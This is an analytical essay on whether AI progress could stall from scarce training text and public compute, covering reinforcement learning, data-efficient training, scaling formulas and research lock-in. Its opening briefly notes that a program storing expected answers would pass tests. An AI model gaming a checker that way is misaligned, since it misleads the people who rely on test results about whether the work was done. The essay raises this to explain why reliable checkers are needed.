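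The method also needs a reliable checker. A program that stored the three expected answers would pass the Fibonacci tests. Better tests can fix this problem for code, but no program can determine whether a history essay is fair or a research plan is worth pursuing. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) reports that such methods work especially well in mathematics and coding but struggle in more open-ended fields. In those fields, developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores as the reward. This again requires human data, because people have to supply the preferences.

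### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the sceptical view. It measures "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. On mathematics tests, the trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models, which had only been pre-trained, overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

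Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it always solves A but never solves B, so its average score on a single attempt rises from 26% to 50%. Given 200 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve A and have a 98% chance of solving B, while the trained model would still solve only A.

*The Invisible Leash* similarly finds that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve instead of expanding it. Research cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also supports this view, showing that base models already check their work and go back to correct it, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that, in one family of models, starting an answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from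 reinforcement learning without any such training.

The opposing side questions the measure because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this stricter measure, training improves results at every number of attempts tested. The objection is serious for tests with short numerical answers, where lucky guesses are easiest.

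*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* proposes that training can produce real novelty by making a model more reliable at small steps it can already perform. The model can then combine these steps into long solutions that the base model would practically never produce. If a solution has ten steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 0.6% of the time. Raising each step to 95% raises the whole to 60%. Whether this is a new ability or a sharpened one is partly a matter of definition, since the base model's chance of success was never exactly zero. The question was still open in October 2026, when the subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* described training's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

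Premise 2 does not depend on fully settling this dispute. Even if training only sharpens abilities the base model already has, raising the share of correct attempts from 2% to nearly 100% is a large gain for users. But such gains would run out once the model could reliably do everything its base model could occasionally do, and further progress would require better pre-training. If training instead builds new abilities from old ones, each success makes somewhat harder problems solvable, and progress could continue as long as developers had good problems and checkers.

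Public researchers can use this substitute more easily than any other, because they can run small experiments on open-weight models with freely available problems. They lack the computing power to make as many attempts as the companies.

### Private and commissioned data

Companies with popular products also collect data from their users. According to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, who sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If an average prompt had 50 tokens, that would be about 46 trillion tokens a year, not far below the 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens of usable public text estimated by Villalobos and colleagues. This comparison overstates the prompts' value as training data, since many are repetitive or trivial and others contain text copied from elsewhere. Privacy rules and opt-outs further reduce the amount companies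 can use.

Prompts also come with users' reactions to the answers, which the web lacks. Burden and colleagues point out that companies ask millions of users to rate answers or choose between two of them, far more people than they could hire. This gives established firms a lasting advantage, because a newcomer needs a good product to attract users and cannot easily match the established products without them.

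Company records are harder to get. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds systems for sharing private data, estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data. That figure is a poor guide to how much training text remains, because it measures all data by size, and an hour of video can take up as much space as a thousand books. The most useful records are also scattered. Medical data, for example, is spread among hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients. Many businesses now connect models to their own files, but a model does not learn from the files it looks up to answer a question. Those files become a substitute for public text only if the business also allows training on them.

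Burden and colleagues worry that established companies hold most of the text written before chatbots became common in 2022, which newcomers can no longer collect without chatbot output mixed in. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value because it is less radioactive. The worry is justified for private email and messages, which only the platforms have, but much less so for web pages, because anyone can download Common Crawl's older archives. The team proposes that holders of clean data share it through a trusted institution for a fee, but admits that existing European competition law would rarely force them to share.

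Anyone with enough money can pay people to produce data. The Information has reported that Mercor, which recruits professionals for this work, owes its rapid growth to the biggest AI companies. Paying experts is far too expensive as a way to get bulk text. If an expert earned $50 an hour and wrote 1,000 tokens an hour, a trillion tokens would cost $50 billion, and Llama 3 used 15 trillion. The money is much better spent on difficult problems with checked answers, since a few thousand good ones can support millions of attempts, or on marking schemes for fields where no automatic checker exists. A university could afford a small set of these, but it has no source of data equivalent to ChatGPT's users.

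### Progress since the warnings

Prominent people have been saying for some time that the supply of text is nearly exhausted. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, The Information described a forecast in Stanford's AI Index that high-quality text would probably run out that year. The article mentions GPT-4 and Claude 3 as current models, which dates it to 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later said that the field had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk made a similar claim.

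AI capabilities kept rising, so the shortage of new human text did not promptly stall progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Capabilities Index scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, gives that model 167. The index rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by about 25 in the next 21.

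This is weaker evidence against premise 2 itself, because new human text may not have stopped reaching the companies. They disclose too little about their data for outsiders to rule out that some of the gain came from public text they had not used before. Growing computing budgets and better algorithms also contributed, and outsiders cannot separate these causes. A developer could test the premise directly by limiting its human text to, say, what it had collected by 2024, then training a series of larger models with only substitutes added. No frontier company has published such a test.

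The index may also give extra weight to the gains that reinforcement learning produces. Tests that a program can mark are the easiest to run on many models, and they resemble the tasks on which developers now train. A model could improve greatly at mathematics and code but much less at work that nobody can mark automatically. Training on checkable tasks was new at this scale in late 2024, so its early gains may have been easier to get than later ones will be.

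All of these substitutes still depend on human writing. Rewriting needs source text and a model that can read it, reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and people send prompts only to a model that is already useful. Old writing can meet these needs, so Premise 2 is doubtful for mathematics, programming and other fields where software can check answers well. It is more plausible for skills that only people can judge, and for knowledge of events and discoveries after the old text was collected.

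## Learning methods that need less data

Premise 3 is that, without shared data and computing power, nobody will find learning methods that need less data. The usual reason to think such methods exist is that children learn to speak from far less language than any large model is trained on.

### The comparison with children

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a ten-year-old has heard 20 to 70 million. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is 390,000 to 1.35 million times as many.

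This ratio makes models look worse at learning than they are, because much of a model's training text supplies facts about subjects that nobody expects a ten-year-old to know, such as contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. Even a perfect learner would need to encounter the facts it could not work out.

Children also see, touch and move. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has often made this point with a rough calculation. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 come to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot explain most of the gap in language.

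Evolution gives children a head start too, but the genome is far too small to hold anything like a language model's training text. The human genome's roughly 3 billion letters would fit into 750 million bytes, while Qwen3's training text takes up well over 100 trillion bytes. Evolution could still have passed on an efficient way of learning. If it did, a much better method than today's exists, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it.

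The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers test its grammar and other language skills. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from changing the model's design or training objective, preparing the text carefully and tuning the settings. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the second round's image-and-text track beat the organisers' own models, which is a further reason to doubt that adding images would be enough.

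The second round also showed a strong link between computing power and scores, even though every team had little text. The standard tracks now limit teams to ten passes through the text, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that they don't limit computing power.

For 2026 the organisers added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, which Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Edman and Fraser's entry, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), was leading this track when they submitted it and scored 11 points above their baseline. Part of the gain came from text that a large language model had summarised and translated, so some of that model's knowledge may have leaked into the small one, as with rewritten web pages. Edman and Fraser also mention that some of the child-directed speech in the official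 collections lowers scores on standard tests, so training a model on the kind of language children hear evidently does not make it learn as they do.

### Fixed text and unlimited computing power

Before their experiments with rewritten web pages, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) how well a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They asked because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training grows about fourfold. In most experiments, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, an amount that would suit a balanced model of only 10 million parameters.

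With standard settings, extra computing power soon made results worse. A model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes through the text, and one with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, which means they learned accidental details of the training text that don't recur elsewhere.

The team's first remedy was stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation (any measure against overfitting). Weight decay shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2. With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models were always better, and their loss was close to

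L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore stay at 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model.

An ensemble is a group of models, trained separately from different random starting points, whose predictions the developer averages. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation by Allen-Zhu and Li, which is that a text often contains several clues to the right answer, and a single network tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained networks pick up different ones.

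| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss | Data efficiency, measured | Data efficiency, estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (limit) | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (limit) | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The last column assumes infinitely large models and, for ensembles, infinitely many of them. The measured gain of 3.75, from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, is safer to rely on.

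An ensemble takes a lot of computing power to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore tried distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. An ensemble of eight models wrote new text, and a single model the same size as one member trained on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A model distilled from a single teacher of its own size even outperformed that teacher. This is surprising given the warnings about model collapse, but the team had kept the original text in the mixture.

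They also continued training an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% of one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That is probably too generous, because they trained the model on the full text with the original settings instead of tuning them in the same way. With 4 billion tokens, just updating the model after smaller batches of text raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%.

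### Where the standard formula goes wrong

Because DeepMind's formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, it implies that halving the training text raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million unique tokens. Shrinking the dataset raised the loss of larger models more. A small model lacks the capacity to learn everything in the text, so removing some of it does less harm.

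Xu and colleagues propose a replacement they call SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ).

U is the number of unique tokens, and A, B, E, α and ρ are fitted to the results. Because size and data are inside the same bracket, whichever is scarcer limits the model's performance, and ρ determines how sharply one limit gives way to the other. The team fitted both formulas to the runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used them to predict the losses at 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the standard formula.

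SoftQ describes small datasets well, but applying it to frontier models would be risky. Its fit implies that a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text would reach a loss of about 0.31, while fits to DeepMind's results put this minimum at 1.7 to 1.8. Differences in the text can hardly explain so wide a gap. Experiments with 400 million tokens are probably too small to determine the minimum.

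The same project found that most of the apparent advantage of one new method, the diffusion language model, came from poor settings for the ordinary model it was compared with. Diffusion models fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and earlier experiments had suggested that they learn much more from repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result at 257 million parameters, with losses of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one (lower is better). With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42.

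Hiding words helps a little when a developer adds it to ordinary training. Xu and colleagues also trained models on copies of the text with random words hidden, and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The improvement on tests of skill is less clear. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would give about 50%.

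Other researchers keep the standard formula and add a penalty for overfitting. The penalty in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the model, and a weight decay of 1.0 reduced overfitting by about 70%. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/Nᵃ + b/Tᵝ + c × Nᵞ/Dᵟ.

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of examples seen, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The exponents and the coefficients a, b and c are all separate fitted values. The three parts of h represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. Since only new data or a smaller model reduces the last part, every fixed dataset has a best model size, beyond which more computing power cannot help.

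Kim and colleagues found no such size when they retuned weight decay for every model. Both results can be right, because Bryant and Liu's constants apply to one set of training choices at a time. But anyone who predicts a stall from such a formula has to assume that developers will stop adjusting their methods, which is close to premise 3.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that assumption matters. With 100 million tokens and fixed settings, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and computing power beyond that raised the predicted loss. The team then measured how the best settings change with scale. The best weight decay rises with model size and the number of passes over the data, and falls with the amount of unique text. Doubling the passes, for example, calls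 for about 58% more weight decay. With these adjustments and ensembles, loss fell to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) built ensembles with less training by saving copies of a single model as it trained. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to make the copies differ, and each copy learned partly from the one before. With 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, this method matched eight separately trained models after less than a quarter as many passes through the data. The best version was 12.9 times as data-efficient as the baseline of Slowrun, a benchmark with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computing power. Reaching that figure took 960 passes, but the gain was already about 12 after 256. The 12.9 cannot be compared with Kim and colleagues' 3.75, which has a different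 baseline.

### Cheap to study, expensive to use

University groups can afford this kind of research. If each member of Kim and colleagues' best ensemble made 16 passes through the text, the whole ensemble took

6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 200 million tokens × 16 passes × 5 models ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Four A100s, the typical academic allocation, could do that in about three days. Finding the right settings takes many more runs, and Baron and colleagues searched for them at 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of passes. Kim and colleagues used processors donated through Google's TPU Research Cloud, and those donations could end. Text is much less of a problem, because a few hundred million tokens from an old open collection are enough.

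The methods are far less useful to a public group that wants a good model, because they need so much computing power. Kim and colleagues' ensemble used about 11,000 times as much as a balanced model trained on the same text. At that ratio, the largest Kempner award at Harvard would be enough to train an ensemble on about 4.4 billion tokens. The 3.75-fold gain would make those tokens as useful as about 17 billion, but the same award could train one balanced model on about 470 billion. Only a group with very little text, such as one working on a small language, would choose the ensemble.

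Learning methods that need less data make up for it by using more computing power, so they offer little to anyone who is short of both. If open data and public computing power collapsed together, outside researchers could still discover such methods in small experiments, but they would often have to leave it to companies to use them.

No published experiment has shown such gains in frontier pre-training. The largest dataset in Kim and colleagues' main experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, and Qwen3's was more than 20,000 times as large. Loss falls at nearly the same rate under every recipe as text is added, which suggests that the gain would persist on larger datasets. If a 3.75-fold gain carried over, it would delay the shortage of text by about 18 months at the growth in demand that Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

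A lack of computing power might rule this out for some time. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, training a second ensemble member is worthwhile once the available computation exceeds 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. That is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens. For Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it is about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 300 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and three times what Villalobos and colleagues expected for the largest runs of 2028. The rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale. Stronger weight decay adds almost no computation, but it mainly helps models that are large for their dataset. Llama 3 was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, while Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters for every token. Companies may have tested all of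 this at a larger scale without publishing the results.

### Does scarcity produce its own remedy?

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan later applied the idea to farming. Japan had little land and developed seeds and fertilisers that raised the yield of each field, while the United States was short of farm workers and developed machines.

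Researchers relied on ensembles and strong regularisation when language datasets were small. Once the web made text plentiful, one pass through the data was usually enough, and these techniques mattered much less in pre-training. Researchers have returned to them as computing power has grown faster than the supply of text. Kim et al., Xu et al. and Baron et al. all give this imbalance as the reason for their work.

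Bryant and Liu calculate that as data becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes. This replaces some data with a cheaper input, but it requires no new methods. The work of Mandal and colleagues is a better example of innovation, because they reached the same loss from the same text with far fewer passes.

The theory also does not quite match who is doing the research. Academic groups already have more text than they can process, so they are mostly responding to a shortage they expect others to face. The frontier companies have the strongest incentive but publish little. Some of the interest is unrelated to price, since the BabyLM organisers also want to study how people acquire language.

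Another economist, W. E. G. Salter, objected to Hicks that a firm wants to cut its total costs and does not care which input it saves. A company that runs short of text might therefore buy private archives or put more effort into reinforcement learning instead of looking for a better way to learn from text. This is a good reason not to count on induced innovation. But other fields also need methods that use less data. Bryant and Liu, of Arena Physica, note that models of physical systems need an expensive simulation for each training example, and medical-imaging models need expert-labelled data. Research on learning from less data would probably continue in those fields even if the large AI companies lost interest.

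### Whether a different kind of learning is needed

LeCun would regard most of this research as improving the wrong kind of system. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice because people already have a world model, an internal sense of how things behave, which they acquired mainly by watching. A new driver can use it to predict what will happen if the car takes a bend too fast, without having to try it. He thinks text contains too little of this knowledge and that predicting the next token is a poor way to acquire it.

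LeCun proposed a design called a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system summarizes what the system observes, and another predicts the summary of what is missing or comes next. The system can therefore learn to predict that a car will turn left without predicting how every leaf behind it will move. To act, it would predict the results of different actions and choose the action whose result best meets its goal.

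Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, offers some support. After training on more than a million hours of video, it needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object. The saving was in robot data, however. A million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and large collections of video are easiest for big platforms to obtain. A method like this could relieve a shortage of text and still need a lot of data.

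The comparison with children also does not prove that present designs have reached their limit. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found changes to the Transformer that save a larger proportion of computing power as scale increases. Researchers had generally assumed that the proportion saved by a design change stays about the same. The best change was adding layers partway through training, which cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their formula predicts a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. When they trained models for ten passes on 100 million tokens, sending the text through the same layers several times reduced overfitting and matched the best standard model with 2.2 times less computing power.

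These are modest gains, and the largest model had 7.4 billion parameters. It matched a 2020 version of GPT-3 with about one-twentieth of the computing power. A standard Transformer built the same way would have needed only 1.8 times as much computing power as the new model, so most of the reduction came from other improvements since 2020.

Chen and colleagues also describe a more radical attempt, HRM-Text, a model with a billion parameters that repeatedly reworks its internal state. Its developers trained it on 40 billion tokens for about $1,500, and on reasoning tests it was competitive with open models two to seven times its size. But they used pairs of instructions and answers instead of ordinary text, and some of the tokens were synthetic, so it is unclear how much the design contributed to the results. University groups could afford to test this at that price.

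If LeCun is right, premise 3 is harder to dismiss than the experiments with weight decay and ensembles suggest. Those experiments show that researchers with modest computers can get several times more out of the same text. A method that learned almost as efficiently as a child would have to be many thousands of times more efficient than current ones, and it might look unremarkable at every size public researchers could test.

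## Whether the field could get stuck on one method

Premise 4 is that a stall would last. It could last even if a better method existed, because researchers may have invested so much in the present method that none of them would gain by being the only one to switch. The economist Brian Arthur worked out how this kind of lock-in can arise.

### Arthur's model

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) imagined people choosing in turn between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. To apply this to AI, suppose researchers enter the field one at a time and in random order. Each chooses between method A, today's data-hungry training, and method B, an alternative. Half lean towards A and half towards B, perhaps because of the problems they work on. Each earlier adopter of a method adds 1 to its value by writing software,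 finding good settings and publishing results that others can use.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who leans towards A | 10 + number using A | 6 + number using B |
| Researcher who leans towards B | 6 + number using A | 10 + number using B |

At first, everyone follows their own preference, but several researchers who lean towards A may arrive in a row by chance. Once A leads by more than 4 users, even researchers who lean towards B choose it. At a lead of 5, for example, A is worth 1 point more to them than B. Each new user widens the lead and gives the next B-leaning researcher a stronger reason to choose A. If people who value both methods equally toss a coin, one method takes over after about 20 choices on average, and the order in which people arrive decides which.

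Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had earlier suggested that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way. In North America, petrol gained a decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers switched to petrol. He thought steam might have done as well with equal development, but advised caution about such engineering claims.

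After lock-in, a small subsidy for B changes nobody's choice, because A's advantage grows with every new user. A very large subsidy would move the whole market to B.

### Adding scarce data and computing power

Two more numbers, both invented for illustration, extend the model to the stall scenario. If a shortage of data lowers the value of A by 3 for everyone, A needs a lead of more than 7 to win over researchers who lean towards B, while B needs a lead of more than 1 to win over the others. If the loss of public computing power also lowers the value of B by 3, because fewer people can test it, both thresholds return to 4.

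| Situation | Lead A needs | Lead B needs | A's chance of winning from an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | more than 4 | more than 4 | 50% |
| Scarce data takes 3 from A | more than 7 | more than 1 | 15% |
| Lost computing power also takes 3 from B | more than 4 | more than 4 | 50% |

The two halves of premise 1 therefore have opposite effects on premise 4. Scarce data makes the field less likely to get stuck on one method, but the loss of public computing power reverses that effect.

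In AI, however, the methods are far from starting equal. If method A leads method B by 100 users, A is worth 96 more than B to a researcher who leans toward B, and a loss of 3 still leaves a difference of 93. Scarcity gives other methods a chance only if it destroys more value than A's users have built up. A complete stall might do that, because A's software and know-how would be worth little to a researcher who wanted to make models more capable, even though they would still help companies run their products. This is a problem for premise 4, because the lock-in would be weaker the more severe the stall was.

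The model also assumes that every new user adds as much as the last. Suppose instead that a method gains nothing from users after the twentieth. A can then never be worth more than 26 to someone who leans towards B. If a government paid 17 researchers to work on B, B would be worth 27 to the next researcher who leans towards it, and that researcher would choose it without a grant. Researchers who lean towards A would stay with A, because it would be worth 30 to them and B at most 26. Arthur similarly concluded that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off. This version is probably closer to AI, since the millionth user of a software library adds little for the next.

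### The cost of leaving neural networks

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can also look like a failure because it does not suit them. She warned that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to work on unusual ideas.

Spiking neural networks may be an example. Their units react only when their inputs change, as biological neurons do. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) explain in *Should attention be all we need?* that these networks would use much less energy but have never caught on, largely because they are difficult to run on standard hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about text diffusion models, which might be better than today's Transformers in the long run but lack efficient hardware. That example is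 now weaker, because little of diffusion's apparent advantage has held up in later tests by Xu and colleagues.

Hardware is only part of what Fishman and Hancox-Li call the switching cost. People who work on neural networks have mature software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, years of experience getting networks to work, and far more published findings than people in any other part of machine learning. A researcher who wanted a Bayesian method, which learns by updating probabilities, to compete at recognising images would have to replace much of this. If her method did worse than a neural network, she could not tell whether the idea was bad or just undeveloped. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to find out is to put similar time and energy into the alternative.

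Convolutional networks, an older design for images, became competitive with Transformers on large image datasets once researchers gave them some of the engineering improvements developed for Transformers. Part of the Transformer's lead had therefore come from the effort people put into it. But the case also suggests that the field is not completely stuck on one method, since researchers went back to the older design and tested it fairly.

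The difficulty of switching matters less for the methods most likely to reduce the need for data in the near future. Strong weight decay and ensembles run on ordinary software and chips. LeCun's JEPA is also a neural network, so a researcher can try it while keeping most of her tools. Lock-in would be most serious if learning from much less data required something other than neural networks.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

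Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed the abstracts of AI papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They used a program to find topics in the text and kept 557 of them, then measured the diversity of research in three ways. One measure, the Rao-Stirling index, adds up

pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

over pairs of topics, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Topics count as close if papers often combine them. A field divided between speech recognition and theorem proving would therefore score higher than one divided between two kinds of image recognition.

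Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, both by this index and by a simpler measure of how evenly research covers the topics. The trend was less consistent by the third measure, which ignores how common each topic is. In samples from after 2015, papers involving companies were less diverse than the rest by all three measures.

That difference became less certain when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each one published. Only 5 of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations were statistically significant at the 5% level. The narrowest organisations included leading universities, such as MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, as well as Google and Microsoft.

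Newer studies also point towards concentration. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and measures inequality among them with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are equally common and close to 1 when a single topic dominates. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then began to rise, possibly because deep learning overshadowed other topics. This conflicts with Klinger and colleagues' finding that diversity increased for several years after 2012, although neither study found diversity still rising at the end of the period it covered.

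*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in random pairs of papers published between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more similar to each other, while the similarity between papers in physics and mathematics hardly changed. The team attributes the change in computer science to a growing concentration on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. The trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

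Part of this trend may come from the growth of AI within computer science. If AI's share of computer science papers grew from 20% to 50%, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%. The average pair would become more similar even if AI research stayed just as varied. Papers in the field have also adopted more uniform layouts, and Bekkerman and colleagues found that standard wording had exaggerated a similar trend in biomedicine.

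These studies are also only indirect evidence about learning methods, because a hundred medical uses of the same neural network make research look varied, while one paper on a truly different way of learning barely changes the total.

The evidence that companies narrow the field is mixed. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that papers written jointly by companies and universities did not differ significantly in content from other papers at two major conferences between 2010 and 2023. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study in which papers by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive. Citation researchers call a paper disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing what came before, so a paper that greatly improves the dominant method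 can also count as disruptive.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) suggests how companies may influence academics. In a sample of about 9,000 AI papers linked to code, mixed teams of academic and industry researchers were closer to industry in the questions they chose and how they worked. Their papers and code were also more successful. Purely academic teams kept their own practices and still wrote most of the literature. Academics who want citations may therefore have a reason to join a company's line of research, but many have not.

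### Whether companies would search alone

If public research on other methods declined, companies would have to explore those methods themselves. Economic models that Klinger and colleagues review suggest that companies would explore too little. A company that tries an unusual method pays for all its failures, while its rivals benefit from any success they can copy. Companies racing each other also prefer research with quick returns.

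A company can keep more of the benefit of its research by keeping it secret, and Google DeepMind already delays some papers. Arthur's model assumes that both technologies are open to everyone, so secrecy changes its results. If secrecy means that each user of a method adds only half a point to its value for others, method A needs a lead of more than 8 users to lock in the field. Secrecy therefore slows lock-in, but it also makes it harder for a new method to gain support.

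Individual researchers may become more secretive as well. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its full potential. He fears that researchers now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. His warning is about mathematics and does not establish that AI researchers already share less. Such a rush might even help a neglected AI method, because a rumour of early success would quickly bring it users.

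Companies have the money to explore other methods. Schneier, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, mentions a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, more than the $135 million in new NSF money for NAIRR. But such spending also draws people out of universities. Houssard cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into industry.

The companies already fund some other approaches. Meta, for example, funded V-JEPA 2. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded his own company to work on world models. A researcher with his reputation can attract investors much more easily than an unknown one with an equally good idea, so his venture is weak evidence that the market would support alternatives in general.

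Several companies are more likely than one to try an unusual method, but only if they make their decisions independently. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance per year of seriously trying a neglected method. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none tries it within ten years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If they all follow the same evidence and fashions, they act like a single company, and the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

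### AI systems that do AI research

Companies increasingly use AI systems to do their research, which could make it easier to leave a dominant method or give people less reason to. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how varied the research is, so Claude's share could grow whether it was testing many methods or refining one.

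*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is a small sample, though a rerun of one case with a different model had a similar outcome.

If agents are better at engineering than at judging what is worth pursuing, they should make it easier to switch methods. Much of what a new method lacks is software and carefully tested settings, which agents could produce without waiting for a community of users. In the version of Arthur's model where benefits level off, agents that did the work of 17 early adopters would get method B started without a subsidy. However, people would still have to decide that B was worth trying, and the same agents would also make it easier to keep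 improving A.

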